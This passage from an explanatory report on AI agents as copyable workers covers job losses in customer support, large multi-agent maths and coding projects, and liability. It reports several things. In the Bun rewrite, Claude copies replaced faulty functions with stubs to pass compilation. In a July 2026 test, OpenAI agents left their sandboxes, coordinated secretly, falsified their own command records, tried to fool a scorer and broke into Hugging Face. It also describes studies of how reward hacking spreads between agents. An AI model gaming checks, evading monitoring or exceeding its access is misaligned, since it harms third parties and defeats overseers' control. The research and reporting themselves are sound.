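There would be fewer of these better jobs, though. Autor and Thompson treat the number of tasks in a job separately from their difficulty, and find that occupations which lose tasks tend to shrink. A company can also use both kinds of AI, with a chatbot for the easy questions and an assistant for the people who take the hard ones. The occupation would then shrink without becoming more exclusive. As models improve, chatbots can also take over harder questions. At its launch, Klarna's chatbot couldn't tell customers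 why the company had refused them certain services. Once a chatbot can do that, human agents will no longer be needed for some of their more demanding conversations.

All this is still a prediction for support work, because neither Klarna's statements nor the study of the software company include data on wages.

### Fewer jobs worldwide, more in the Philippines

In July 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told an audience at the US Federal Reserve that some job categories were "totally, totally gone". His clearest example was customer support, according to HCAMag's *AI was supposed to gut the outsourcing industry. So far, it hasn't*.

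Most of those jobs still exist. Revelio Labs, a workforce data firm, reported in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026) that worldwide call center employment was 5.3% below its peak in December 2023. Revelio says the fall began in rich countries and ended more than a decade of growth. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics expects American customer service employment to keep falling until 2034, according to Contact Center Pipeline (2025). In the middle-income countries Revelio studied, half of the workers who moved on went to other jobs in customer service, sales or offices, usually for less pay.

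Call centres can shrink without dismissing anyone. About 60% of support workers leave each year, according to industry estimates cited by Brynjolfsson and colleagues. At that rate, a centre with 1,000 staff would lose 600 in a year and could cut its workforce by 5.3% by hiring only 547 replacements. Some people who left for lower-paid jobs may have done so for reasons unrelated to AI, and people who would otherwise have been hired do not appear among the leavers.

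Contact centres and other outsourcing firms in the Philippines kept adding jobs, taking on about 60,000 more workers in 2025, according to their industry association, cited in the Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry. So why is it still growing?* (November 2026).

Both can be true because one country can grow while the total falls. If the world had 10 million call-centre workers at the peak, a 5.3% fall would mean 530,000 fewer jobs. The Philippines could still add 60,000 in that time if other countries lost 590,000. The figures also cover different periods and types of work. The Philippine figure is for a single year and includes jobs in areas such as accounting and IT. PITON-Global, an outsourcing firm, says contact centres make up about 87% of the workforce.

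Employment growth in the Philippines has also slowed. Employment nearly doubled between 2016 and 2025, to 2 million, according to Outsource Accelerator's *AI boom is growing offshore call centers, not shrinking them*. That averages roughly 7% a year, whereas 60,000 extra workers amount to about 3%.

AI may have helped the Philippines to win work from richer countries. Hiru News reports that about 70% of the country's outsourcing work comes from North America. At the software company, the assistant improved the English of workers in the Philippines more than that of workers in the United States. The economist Emma Harrington told Fortune (2026) that companies can trade labour across borders more easily when AI reduces language barriers. An American company that might once have hired a novice in Ohio because customers found her easier to understand may now get equally good work for less from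 a novice in Manila who uses AI.

Cheaper support can also increase demand for it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculated that the software company could handle the same number of problems with 12% fewer hours of work. But some people avoid contacting support because they expect a long wait and a poor answer. If better service led enough of them to get in touch, the company would need as many hours as before.

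The employment figures don't show how much of either change is due to AI. The 5.3% worldwide fall in Revelio's figures coincided with the spread of chatbots, but companies may also have cut their support budgets or improved their websites so that fewer customers needed help. Moving 1,000 jobs from Ohio to Manila lowers employment in the US and raises it in the Philippines, with or without AI. The worldwide total stays the same, so one-for-one relocation can't explain the worldwide fall. To estimate AI's share, researchers would have to compare companies that adopted chatbots with similar companies that didn't, and count the jobs at their contractors at home and abroad.

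## Thousands of AI agents working on one problem

Each copy of a customer support chatbot deals with its own customer and doesn't need to work with the others. In 2026, a few directors instead put many copies to work on a single job. OpenAI used about 10,000 agents to solve a famous problem about fluids, the startup Axiom Math used dozens to check the longest proof in mathematics, and one engineer used 64 to translate a large program into another programming language.

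### 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes problem

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as air and water move, and engineers rely on them to design aircraft. For about 90 years mathematicians didn't know whether, under these equations, a fluid that starts out moving smoothly could reach infinite speed in a finite time. The question was one of the Millennium Prize Problems, which each carry a $1 million prize (Quanta Magazine, *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*). On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a proof that the speed can become infinite, even if the outside force on the fluid is smooth.

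According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company's staff chose the goal after hearing a rumour on 1 September that somebody had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems. They decided to try a new internal model on all the open ones. They divided the agents into groups whose members could message each other, run code and read a saved copy of the internet. Some groups tried to prove that fluids always stay smooth, while others tried to prove the opposite.

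The agents also got some easier problems, including the same question for a fluid without viscosity, the internal friction that smooths out motion. Nearly 100 agents solved a version of it in about 50 hours. The staff then moved agents from the other prize problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them this solution to build on. The staff encouraged the groups to try different approaches, and later used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to gather each group's most useful findings and pass them on. A group of about 10,000 agents reached the proof 88 hours after the start. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, spent 17 more hours translating the proof into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

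OpenAI's executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The agents wrote about 300 billion tokens (words or parts of words) across all the problems. The programmer Simon Willison calculated that these would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. At the same price, the 130 billion tokens used on Navier–Stokes would cost $6.5 million.

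Credit for the result is in dispute. The rumour came from work by Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, who had solved a version of the problem without viscosity. OpenAI acknowledges that they were first with that result and denies that its researchers or agents saw any of their work before it was released. It can't rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products helped improve its models.

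### Dozens of agents on a 15,000-page proof

In mathematics, a group is a collection of transformations, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups. About 100 mathematicians wrote more than 500 articles to prove that they had a complete list of them. In October 2026 Axiom Math released a Lean version of this proof that its agents had written in 24 days. It is 43.1 million lines long, according to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026).

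Axiom's staff gave the agents an initial blueprint. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, shows that it had 108 milestones and drew on 139 papers and books. Huxiu's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026) reports that the work also broke down into about 380 smaller tasks.

Lean makes it easier to divide a proof among many agents. Suppose step 40 of a proof depends on step 12. Once somebody has stated step 12 precisely in Lean, one agent can use it in step 40 while another is still proving it. DAPLab (2026), a laboratory at Columbia University, used this principle to build a platform that links all the statements in a tree. In 11 days, Anthropic's Claude used the platform to prove 29,500 intermediate theorems and produce the first computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

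A small core program in Lean checked every step in Axiom's 43.1 million lines, so nobody had to read them to confirm that the logic was sound. The program can't check whether the definitions mean what mathematicians intended, so people still have to do that.

The agents' work exposed 34 notable problems in the published arguments. The most serious was in the proof of the Unbalanced Group Theorem, where a claim from 1986 turned out to be false. According to Huxiu, Axiom worked with the group theorists Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon to prove a new theorem that closed the gap. Many people were involved in the project, and Cureton and colleagues list 31 contributors.

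### One engineer and 64 copies of Claude

Jarred Sumner created Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs. Its 535,496 lines of code were written in Zig, a language that requires programmers to release memory themselves, and mistakes in doing so caused crashes. Rust, a different language, catches many of these mistakes before the program runs. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Sumner estimates that translating the code would have taken three engineers who knew it about a year. He did it in 11 days in May 2026 with an early version of the model Claude Fable 5. Sumner works for Anthropic, which makes Claude.

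Sumner first spent three hours discussing with Claude how to translate each kind of Zig code, which produced a written guide. He then had Claude translate three of the 1,448 files as a trial. For the full job, up to 64 copies worked at once. One copy translated a file, two others looked for reasons the translation was wrong, and a fourth made the corrections. The reviewers saw only the changed code and none of the translator's reasoning, so that they wouldn't adopt its assumptions. When the finished translation produced about 16,000 error messages, the copies divided those up too.

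At first the copies got in each other's way. Within minutes, one put unfinished changes into temporary storage, another took changes out again, and then a copy ran a command to discard unsaved work. Sumner banned such commands and gave each group of 16 copies its own working folder. Later, when he asked for code that would compile, Claude replaced some of the faulty functions with empty stand-ins, so he told the reviewers to reject code that needed a long comment to excuse it.

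The final step was to run Bun's own tests, which make more than a million checks. Sumner accepted the translation only after it had passed every test on six platforms and he had confirmed that none were being skipped. Users and developers still found 19 new faults, all since fixed. One came from a line of code that Zig always runs but Rust leaves out of the finished program.

The work cost around $165,000 at public prices, or about $10 an hour for each copy if all 64 ran throughout. That figure excludes the years people had spent writing the tests. Without those tests, Sumner would have had no quick way to find out whether the million new lines of code worked.

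### Repeated attempts and shared blind spots

More copies can help by making independent attempts at the same problem. If each has a chance p of solving it, and the attempts are unrelated, the chance that at least one of n copies succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

Copies of one model aren't fully independent, since they share its weights. Suppose a model solves 1% of hard problems on each attempt. It might have a 1% chance on every problem, or it might have a blind spot that leaves it no chance on half of them and a 2% chance on each of the rest.

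| Copies | Chance of success, no blind spot | Chance of success, blind spot on half the problems |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 9.1% |
| 100 | 63% | 43% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 50% |

With one copy or ten, the director can hardly tell the two models apart. With 1,000, the blind spot accounts for nearly all the failures, and adding 9,000 more copies wouldn't help. Splitting the 1,000 between this model and a second one with unrelated blind spots would raise the chance of success to 75%. OpenAI had only one model family to use, but it may have kept its groups from all getting stuck in the same place by steering them towards different approaches.

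Repeated attempts also need a way to recognise success. If one of 1,000 agents finds a valid proof, the proof checker Lean can pick it out, but if the agents each write a marketing plan, somebody has to read all 1,000. The plan most agents favour may just reflect a mistake they share.

### Dividing the work and sharing what turns up

When copies divide a job, the steps that must be done in sequence limit how quickly they can finish it. Suppose a translation takes one copy 1,000 hours, 50 of which are spent on such steps. A hundred copies can share the other 950 hours of work and finish in 59.5 hours. Ten thousand copies would need just over 50 hours, so adding 9,900 copies saves less than ten hours.

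Copies can also share discoveries. Once 100 of OpenAI's agents had solved the version of the problem without viscosity, thousands of others could start from their solution. Human mathematicians share results too, but they take longer to absorb a new proof. But agents also share mistakes, and sometimes misconduct, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into another company's systems in July 2026.

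The agents working on Navier–Stokes sent 2.7 million messages. If 10,000 agents sent them all over 88 hours, each sent an average of about three an hour. That suggests they worked alone most of the time, though a single message with the right idea could have mattered.

### What the extra agents added

OpenAI has published no comparison in which 100 or 1,000 copies of the same model tried Navier–Stokes. The closest comparison is with the easier problem, which took at most 5,000 agent-hours (100 agents for 50 hours), while the Navier–Stokes proof took up to 880,000. Navier–Stokes may have been that much harder, or many of the extra agents may have contributed nothing. The staff also switched to a better-trained version of the model partway through, so the timing of the proof doesn't show whether more agents or a more skilled model made the difference.

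According to Imas and colleagues, Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, attributes less than 10% of recent breakthroughs to coordination between agents, and the rest to what a single agent can do over a long period. This is one insider's judgement, not a measurement. The number of agents could still contribute more than 10%, because thousands of agents can raise the chance of success without coordinating. Imas and colleagues also report that agents trained to work as a group can easily end up working independently.

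In 2026 work that Imas and colleagues also cite, Toby Ord estimated the returns to adding agents more precisely. He found that output grows roughly as n^γ, where n is the number of agents and γ is between 0.48 and 0.68. If γ were 1, doubling the number of agents would double output.

| Agents | Output if γ = 0.48 | Output if γ = 0.68 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 9 | 23 |
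| 10,000 | 83 | 525 |

A director with 100 agents therefore pays 100 times as much for 9 to 23 times the output. Letting one agent reason for longer gives roughly twice the gain of adding agents, but it takes more time, and Imas and colleagues point out that Ord's figures leave out the value of finishing sooner. If the last row applied to Navier–Stokes, which is a bold extrapolation, a single agent would have needed between ten months and five years to do what 10,000 did in 88 hours. Saving that much time gives a company that is rushing because of a rumour a good reason to pay for more agents despite the poor returns.

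### Why groups fail, and why they are improving

Older results were worse. Cemri and colleagues (2025) found that multi-agent systems failed on 41 to 87% of tasks because agents misunderstood each other, lost information in handovers or didn't check the work properly. Kim and colleagues (2025) found that adding agents lowered performance by 39 to 70% on planning tasks where each step depended on the one before. Groups without coordination also amplified errors by up to 17.2 times. Much stronger models have since replaced the ones in these tests, but the reasons for failure are still relevant, and Sumner's copies misunderstood each other within minutes.

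Suppose four agents have to choose between two job candidates. All four know that Ann has better references than Bob, but only one knows that Ann forged them. The group will choose well only if that agent speaks up and the others take its evidence seriously. *Why one AI is better than four* (Azhar and Warren, 2026) describes how Anthropic gave groups of four agents decisions like this. With most model families, the groups chose correctly in only 17 to 36% of runs, whereas one agent with all the evidence was nearly always right. The agents could reason from the facts but often failed to combine them through discussion. A director who can fit all the evidence into one agent's instructions should therefore try that before using a group.

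One model, Mythos 5, got about 85% right in groups, so the weakness isn't inherent to copies. Management scholar Ethan Mollick had expected that people would have to design teams of agents much as they design companies. In *The Dot and the Swarm*, Mollick (2026) admits he was wrong, because AI is learning to organise the work itself. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* similarly forecasts that developers will stop assigning fixed roles and will train models to start and coordinate as many copies as a job needs.

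The futurist Ramez Naam (2026) doubts that large groups of agents will dramatically increase what AI can do. He made this case in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, a few weeks after the Navier–Stokes proof. Ord's estimates support him on cost, since returns that fall this fast make a million agents a very expensive substitute for a better model. But the estimates don't rule out better coordination, which would raise γ. Imas and colleagues treat γ as what limits how large a firm of AI copies can grow.

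### How many copies the chips can run

Dividing the number of tokens a stock of chips can produce each second by the number each copy uses gives an estimate of how many copies the chips can run. *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?*, a blog post, does this for early 2026. It assumes that the world had AI chips equivalent to 6 million Nvidia H200s, with 60% running models and the rest doing other work such as training. That leaves 3.6 million chips, or 450,000 machines with eight chips each. A machine produces 3,000 tokens a second at full load but runs at half load on average, because operators keep spare capacity for busy periods. If each copy writes 100 tokens a second, one machine supports 15 copies, and the world could run about 6.8 million at once.

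The answer depends heavily on the figure of 100. If 10,000 agents worked on Navier–Stokes for the full 88 hours, they averaged about 41 tokens a second each. Sumner's 64 copies averaged about 11 each, probably because they often had to wait for tests and other programs to finish.

| Tokens per second per copy | Copies the same chips could run |
|---|---|
| 100 (the blog post's assumption) | 6.8 million |
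| 41 (Navier–Stokes agents) | 16 million |
| 11 (copies translating Bun) | 60 million |

The estimates in the lower rows are probably too high. A stronger model may produce fewer tokens per chip, and the blog post leaves out the computing power needed for reading, although Sumner's copies read more than 70 billion tokens and wrote only 690 million. But a copy can run for all 168 hours of a week, so 6.8 million copies running constantly would work as many hours as 28 million people on 40-hour weeks.

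Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that the chips shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents, a similarly wide range. Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, calculated in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) that whoever trained the first human-level AI could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for a year. For example, if training takes 10^30 calculations and a copy needs 10^14 a second, the same number of calculations could run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or about 317 million copies for a year. No developer has yet carried out a training run of that size, so Karnofsky's figure doesn't describe what one company could do today. His reasoning still holds, because a developer that finishes training a model has a large stock of chips on which to run it.

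Under the blog post's assumptions, 10,000 agents need only about 5,300 chips, a tiny share of the world's supply. But few organisations can set aside that many for one problem, and the model that solved Navier–Stokes wasn't available to anyone outside OpenAI.

### What one copy can do

Extra copies are worth little if a single copy can't do the job acceptably. GDPval, a test by OpenAI, tests models on work from 44 occupations, such as writing a report or making a spreadsheet. Imas and colleagues report that leading models in 2025 matched or beat experienced professionals on 48 to 71% of these tasks. The Remote Labor Index, by Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, tests agents on whole freelance projects in fields such as architecture and video production. In its first results, from October 2025, the best agent completed only 2.5% of the projects to a standard a client would accept.

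Models have improved a great deal since then, so both scores are out of date as measures of skill, although the six models that Epoch AI tried fell short of its standard for an employee. The gap between the scores is still informative. GDPval gives the model a well-defined task with the necessary materials, whereas a freelance project may involve many files, unfamiliar software and days of work. Mercor, the company that hires professionals to train AI, found a similar gap in its tests in banking, consulting, law and medicine. Models scored 67% on single tasks but 24% on work with several steps, in results from 2025 and 2026 that Imas and colleagues cite.

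When the director has to have results checked by hand, the checking time per usable result depends on how often each copy succeeds. Suppose a director gives each of 1,000 copies a different project, and a person needs half an hour to judge each result. At a success rate of 71%, 500 hours of checking yield 710 usable projects, or about 42 minutes of checking for each. At 2.5%, the same 500 hours yield 25, or 20 hours for each. Doubling the number of copies wouldn't change the checking time per usable project. At the lower success rate, the director might do better to hire freelancers.

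### Work that gains most from numbers

The jobs that gain most from extra copies are those where a machine can check the result easily and reliably. In mathematics, a thousand failed attempts use compute but hardly any of a person's time, so a director can accept a very low success rate if one success is valuable enough. Searching a program for security flaws is similar, if an agent can demonstrate each flaw by making the program fail. Translating software into another programming language also gains a lot, because the work splits into thousands of files and the old program's tests still apply to the new one. The gain is smaller if the tests are poor, because faults will reach users.

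Much professional work has no quick way to check whether an answer is right. A company that asks 10,000 agents whether to buy a rival can't soon find out which of them are correct. If the agents all overlook the same problem with the rival's debts, their agreement may make the company more confident in a bad decision. Extra agents help even less with negotiating the purchase, because each offer depends on the reply to the last one.

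The three projects also needed people who knew the subject well. Axiom turned to two group theorists whose work was part of the classification. Sumner had written the first version of Bun. The AI copies saved him a year of translation, but he still had to notice when 64 of them were doing the wrong thing.

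## The July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents and who is liable

Two months before its agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, OpenAI lost control of another large group of copies that it had set to work separately on a cybersecurity test. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 then took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

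### From a request for help to a break-in

ExploitGym tests how well a model can attack software. Each agent receives a program with a known weakness and has to exploit it to retrieve a secret piece of text called a flag. In early July 2026, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on these tasks. Each worked in a sandbox, a virtual computer that was meant to be cut off from the internet and from the other agents.

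All the agents downloaded software packages from the same internal store. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), an inquiry by a non-profit that evaluates AI models, traces the main message board to one agent on 8 July. This agent had concluded that its task was impossible. It had also noticed that other agents could see any folders it created in the store, so it created one whose name was a request for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

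The agents soon worked out how the test generated its flags, so any of them could produce the right answer without attacking anything. However, some had read the published paper on ExploitGym and believed an automated scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag, so they set out to fool it. One agent with a large budget handed out hundreds of assignments, and the recipients often passed parts of them on. Some agents tried to replace the target programs with easier ones, and others tried to falsify the records of their own commands. Agents that had nearly used up their budgets agreed to experiments that would probably make them fail, so the rest could learn from the result.

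The agents began attacking Hugging Face to search its private data for earlier attempts at the test or details of the scorer. On 10 July one of them found working Hugging Face credentials left exposed on the internet. The next morning it used a previously unknown flaw to make the company's servers reveal private files, and that afternoon another agent ran its own commands on them. The group then collected more credentials and moved from server to server. Early on 12 July most of the agents stopped running, for reasons METR couldn't establish, and Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day.

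Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company had found no evidence of tampering with its public models. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI connected the attack to its own test only on 20 July. By then its agents had also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

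### A check that didn't exist

METR examined the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. Of these, 97 wanted access to the scorer or information about it, 89 were looking for solutions or other agents' attempts, and only 21 mentioned helping their peers. The scorer was the main motive for about 60% of the agents, and solutions or other attempts were the main motive for about 30%, though the two were often hard to tell apart. OpenAI puts more weight on agents looking up answers, but that motive explains less of what happened after they had worked out the flags and no longer needed the answers.

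The agents also wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had found their flags, and they broke into another company to get round that check. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so they could have passed by submitting the flags they had already worked out.

Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few refused to take part. When one agent asked whether it could email a dataset's owner from a hijacked system, another vetoed the idea as manipulation of a real person. METR's search found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none did.

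These findings about motives are less certain than the counts of agents and messages. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 records of agents' work, many of them millions of tokens long. They had to leave most of the reading to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. It made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. OpenAI also set the scope of the inquiry and could remove non-public information from the report, although METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except what the report notes.

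### What copying added, and what the test added

About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of one unreleased research model, and they were similar enough that they often had the same idea separately. Some agents had started another message board five hours before the main one. Two agents independently invented personal mailboxes, and at least three found ways to falsify the output of their commands before a widely shared method appeared. The agents also understood messages too short for an outsider to follow easily. METR suggests this may be because they were copies of the same or similar models working on similar tasks.

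The agents' shared inclinations also help explain why so few stayed out of the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before it began, over 90% joined in. Among 533 human security experts, more would probably have refused, and at least one would probably have warned Hugging Face.

The false belief about the scorer spread through both the copies' shared habits and the message board. A person who misunderstood the ExploitGym paper might have wasted only her own week, but an agent that arrived on the board could read within minutes that the scorer was strict and plan its work around that mistake. New methods spread just as easily, because agents posted working code that others could run immediately.

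Identical weights weren't essential, though. The remaining attackers, about 5%, were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a different OpenAI model. The two models may have learned similar habits in training. OpenAI trains some agents to work together and believes this taught other agents to communicate where they weren't supposed to. Its review also found that a training run that contributed to the research model rewarded complex cheating, which became more common during the run.

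The test gave these agents a reason to cheat. The ExploitGym paper estimates that 30 to 40% of the test's target programs can't be exploited in the intended way. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

OpenAI had also left out safeguards that it uses for customers, because it wanted to measure everything the models could do. When it later ran the test with ChatGPT's normal instructions and surrounding software, attempts to compromise infrastructure became more than 100 times rarer. OpenAI had monitors that read agents' reasoning but wasn't running them during the original test. It says that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

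OpenAI also missed earlier warnings. An internal team saw an agent using a message board in late May. On 4 July, heavy use by agents crashed the software store, and rebuilding it happened to erase an earlier message board. The people in charge of the response didn't know what the board had been for, so OpenAI resumed the tests with the store still shared. The attack probably wouldn't have happened without the impossible tasks and the shared store, and one agent's workaround would have been much less likely to lead to it if there hadn't been thousands of similar agents.

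### How one cheat becomes many

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents to test whether agents pick up cheating from each other. Each agent had to write a program and could run tests on it, but one of the tests was wrong. For example, a test for a calculator might expect 2 + 2 to be 5. An honest agent would write a working calculator and fail that test, or report it. A cheating agent would break the instructions by adding a line that returns 5 whenever someone enters 2 + 2.

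When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams that shared a record of everyone's previous submissions and whether the automatic tests had accepted each one. 94% of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Seeing the cheat was only one cause. A third of the team members cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty, because their instructions said that code which passed the visible tests would be accepted. In a later experiment where Vaid controlled what was in the record, a single accepted cheat raised the share of cheaters from 44% to 96%. That effect is large, but much smaller than the gap between 4% and 94%.

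In one experiment, cheating spread among AI agents even though an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats. Of the agents that then saw those cheats, 34% cheated too. An agent can still learn from a rejected cheat how to pass the faulty test.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the code of six neighbours. No code was marked as accepted, and one planted agent cheated in every round. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. These networks resemble the Hugging Face case more closely than the teams do, because OpenAI's agents also never saw the scorer accept a cheat. But when Vaid gave the networks a second programming problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread of cheating depends heavily on the task.

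Whether an agent copies a cheat also depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat 84 times and reported the faulty test every time. Most of the other models were far more likely to cheat after seeing one. A developer can't assume its own models are immune, because other researchers cited by Vaid found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats much more often than GPT-5.5 did.

Warning agents about a faulty test helps most before the first cheat is accepted. When an honest agent warned its team, 20% of agents cheated if the existing cheat had no label, but 82% did if it was already recorded as accepted.

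About 80% of the agents were copies of one OpenAI model, every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. None of the experiments compared a team of copies with a team of different models. They therefore support the idea that cheating spreads between agents, but do not show how much identical weights contribute to the spread.

### When nobody is in charge of safety

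Contagion doesn't explain why no agent told a human. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) examines a possible reason, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. People are less likely to help in an emergency when others are present, because each can leave it to someone else.

In the main experiment, agents built a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a condition that can kill quickly. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. It couldn't do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and money. Of the 100 patients used for the final check, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 to meet the 95% target. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, so the average would be at least $1,445.

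A single agent worked on the whole program, while in the team version a manager divided the job among eight coders running on the same model. With Mythos Preview, the strongest model tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's programs than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other Claude models and much smaller for the two weakest models.

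Srinivasan and colleagues then tried several ways to close the gap on this task.

| Change to the team | Result |
|---|---|
| A group chat | Helped two of the models, but only partly |
| Reviews of each other's work, even with a focus on safety | Didn't close the gap |
| Telling every coder to take responsibility for safety | Didn't close the gap |
| A written safety specification for the whole program | Small and inconsistent gains |
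| One coder as safety lead, with power to change any file | Worked with three of the five models |
| Safety lead and written specification together | Worked with all five models |

Judging by the records, the gap seems to have arisen because coders in a team were less likely to test the complete program on real data, and so less likely to discover that it missed patients. When they did discover the problem, they more often ignored it or left it to somebody else. These differences in testing, discovery and repair statistically accounted for 84% of the gap. Having a lead helped because one agent then had both the duty to look at the whole program and the power to fix it.

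Teams also did worse on a second task, building a news recommender that should avoid misinformation, but diffusion of responsibility clearly explained the gap for only one model. All the models came from Anthropic, and another Claude model judged which agents had avoided responsibility. The 84% is a statistical estimate, because the researchers didn't randomly decide which teams would test their programs.

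This explains the silence of OpenAI's agents better than it explains their attack. One agent considered reporting exposed credentials and decided that it wasn't its task, much as a coder ignored a fault in someone else's part of the program. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face had abandoned their tasks, while the coders did harm by keeping to theirs. OpenAI also couldn't have appointed a safety lead for a team it didn't know existed. In its test, only people or monitors outside the group could have done that job.

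### California's case against OpenAI

Nobody at OpenAI had directed the agents to break in. As KQED put it, the models "were told to hack" but not to leave the building. California argues that OpenAI is responsible anyway, and its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company in San Francisco on 16 November.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on state law against unfair, unlawful or deceptive business practices and on public nuisance law, which covers activities that harm the community at large, such as polluting a river. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and alleges that, while promising strict control and constant oversight, OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous and ignored or missed signs that they had escaped.

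California also alleges that OpenAI officials admitted to losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing, and that the company obstructed the investigation by refusing to give details of all the incidents it knew about (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). The state wants a judge to order changes at OpenAI and make it give up any profits from the practices in question (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). A coalition of attorneys general, including Iowa's, has also accused the company of putting their states' residents at risk.

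OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri told Boone that the suit seems to single out one company for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He pointed to the reports OpenAI has published and the safeguards it has strengthened since July, and said the company would keep working with the attorney general.

No court has ruled on these allegations. Some of the strongest evidence for them comes from OpenAI, which admits that its staff saw a message board in May and that its monitors weren't running on the test. The company can say in its defence that it had tested the sandbox and that the agents escaped through flaws nobody knew about. The two sides also disagree about how OpenAI discovered its loss of control. California says the company claims to have learned of it from Hugging Face, whereas OpenAI says in its report that its own security alert led to the discovery and that it then notified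 Hugging Face.

The suit challenges OpenAI's conduct. Hugging Face would probably have to bring its own claim to recover what it spent investigating and repairing the damage.

### How companies answer for AI workers

When an employee harms a customer in the course of her work, the law in many countries makes her employer pay, even if the employer did nothing wrong. This rule applies only if the employee has broken a legal duty. An AI worker has no legal duties, so claimants need other grounds for holding the companies behind it liable.

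One approach is to treat the AI's words as the company's own. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a man whose grandmother had died asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It wrongly told him that he could apply for the reduction after travelling. The airline refused to pay and argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot had said. A small claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected this, held that the airline had failed to take reasonable care over the chatbot's accuracy, and awarded him about 650 Canadian dollars in damages. It reasoned that customers can't be expected to know that one part of a company's website is less reliable than another. The decision doesn't bind other courts, but this reasoning is simple to apply.

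*Mobley v. Workday* extends the argument from the company that uses an AI system to the one that makes it. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's recruitment software, and was rejected each time. He alleges that the software discriminates by race, age and disability. Workday replied that it wasn't the employer. In July 2024 a federal judge in California let the case continue on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent in the legal sense, because they had delegated to it the traditional task of rejecting candidates. In 2025 she allowed Mobley to pursue the age claim on behalf of other applicants aged 40 or over.

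Those rulings did not decide whether the software discriminated. They matter for copyable workers because bias in software used by many firms can affect far more applicants than a biased recruiter at one firm. Workday told the court that its customers had used its software to reject 1.1 billion applications in the period covered by the case.

California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, prevents a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from escaping liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. If Hugging Face sued there, OpenAI couldn't use that defence. It could still argue that it couldn't have foreseen the attack, that something else caused the damage, or that Hugging Face was partly to blame for weaknesses in its own systems.

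The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. It counts software, including AI, as a product. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that its maker was careless. A court can order the maker to disclose evidence. It can also presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the damage, if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be true.

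Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that isn't used purely for work, and the loss of private data. Hugging Face, as a company, couldn't claim, and neither could a European passenger whose only loss was overpaying for a flight, as Moffatt did.

### One wrong sentence, 10,000 times

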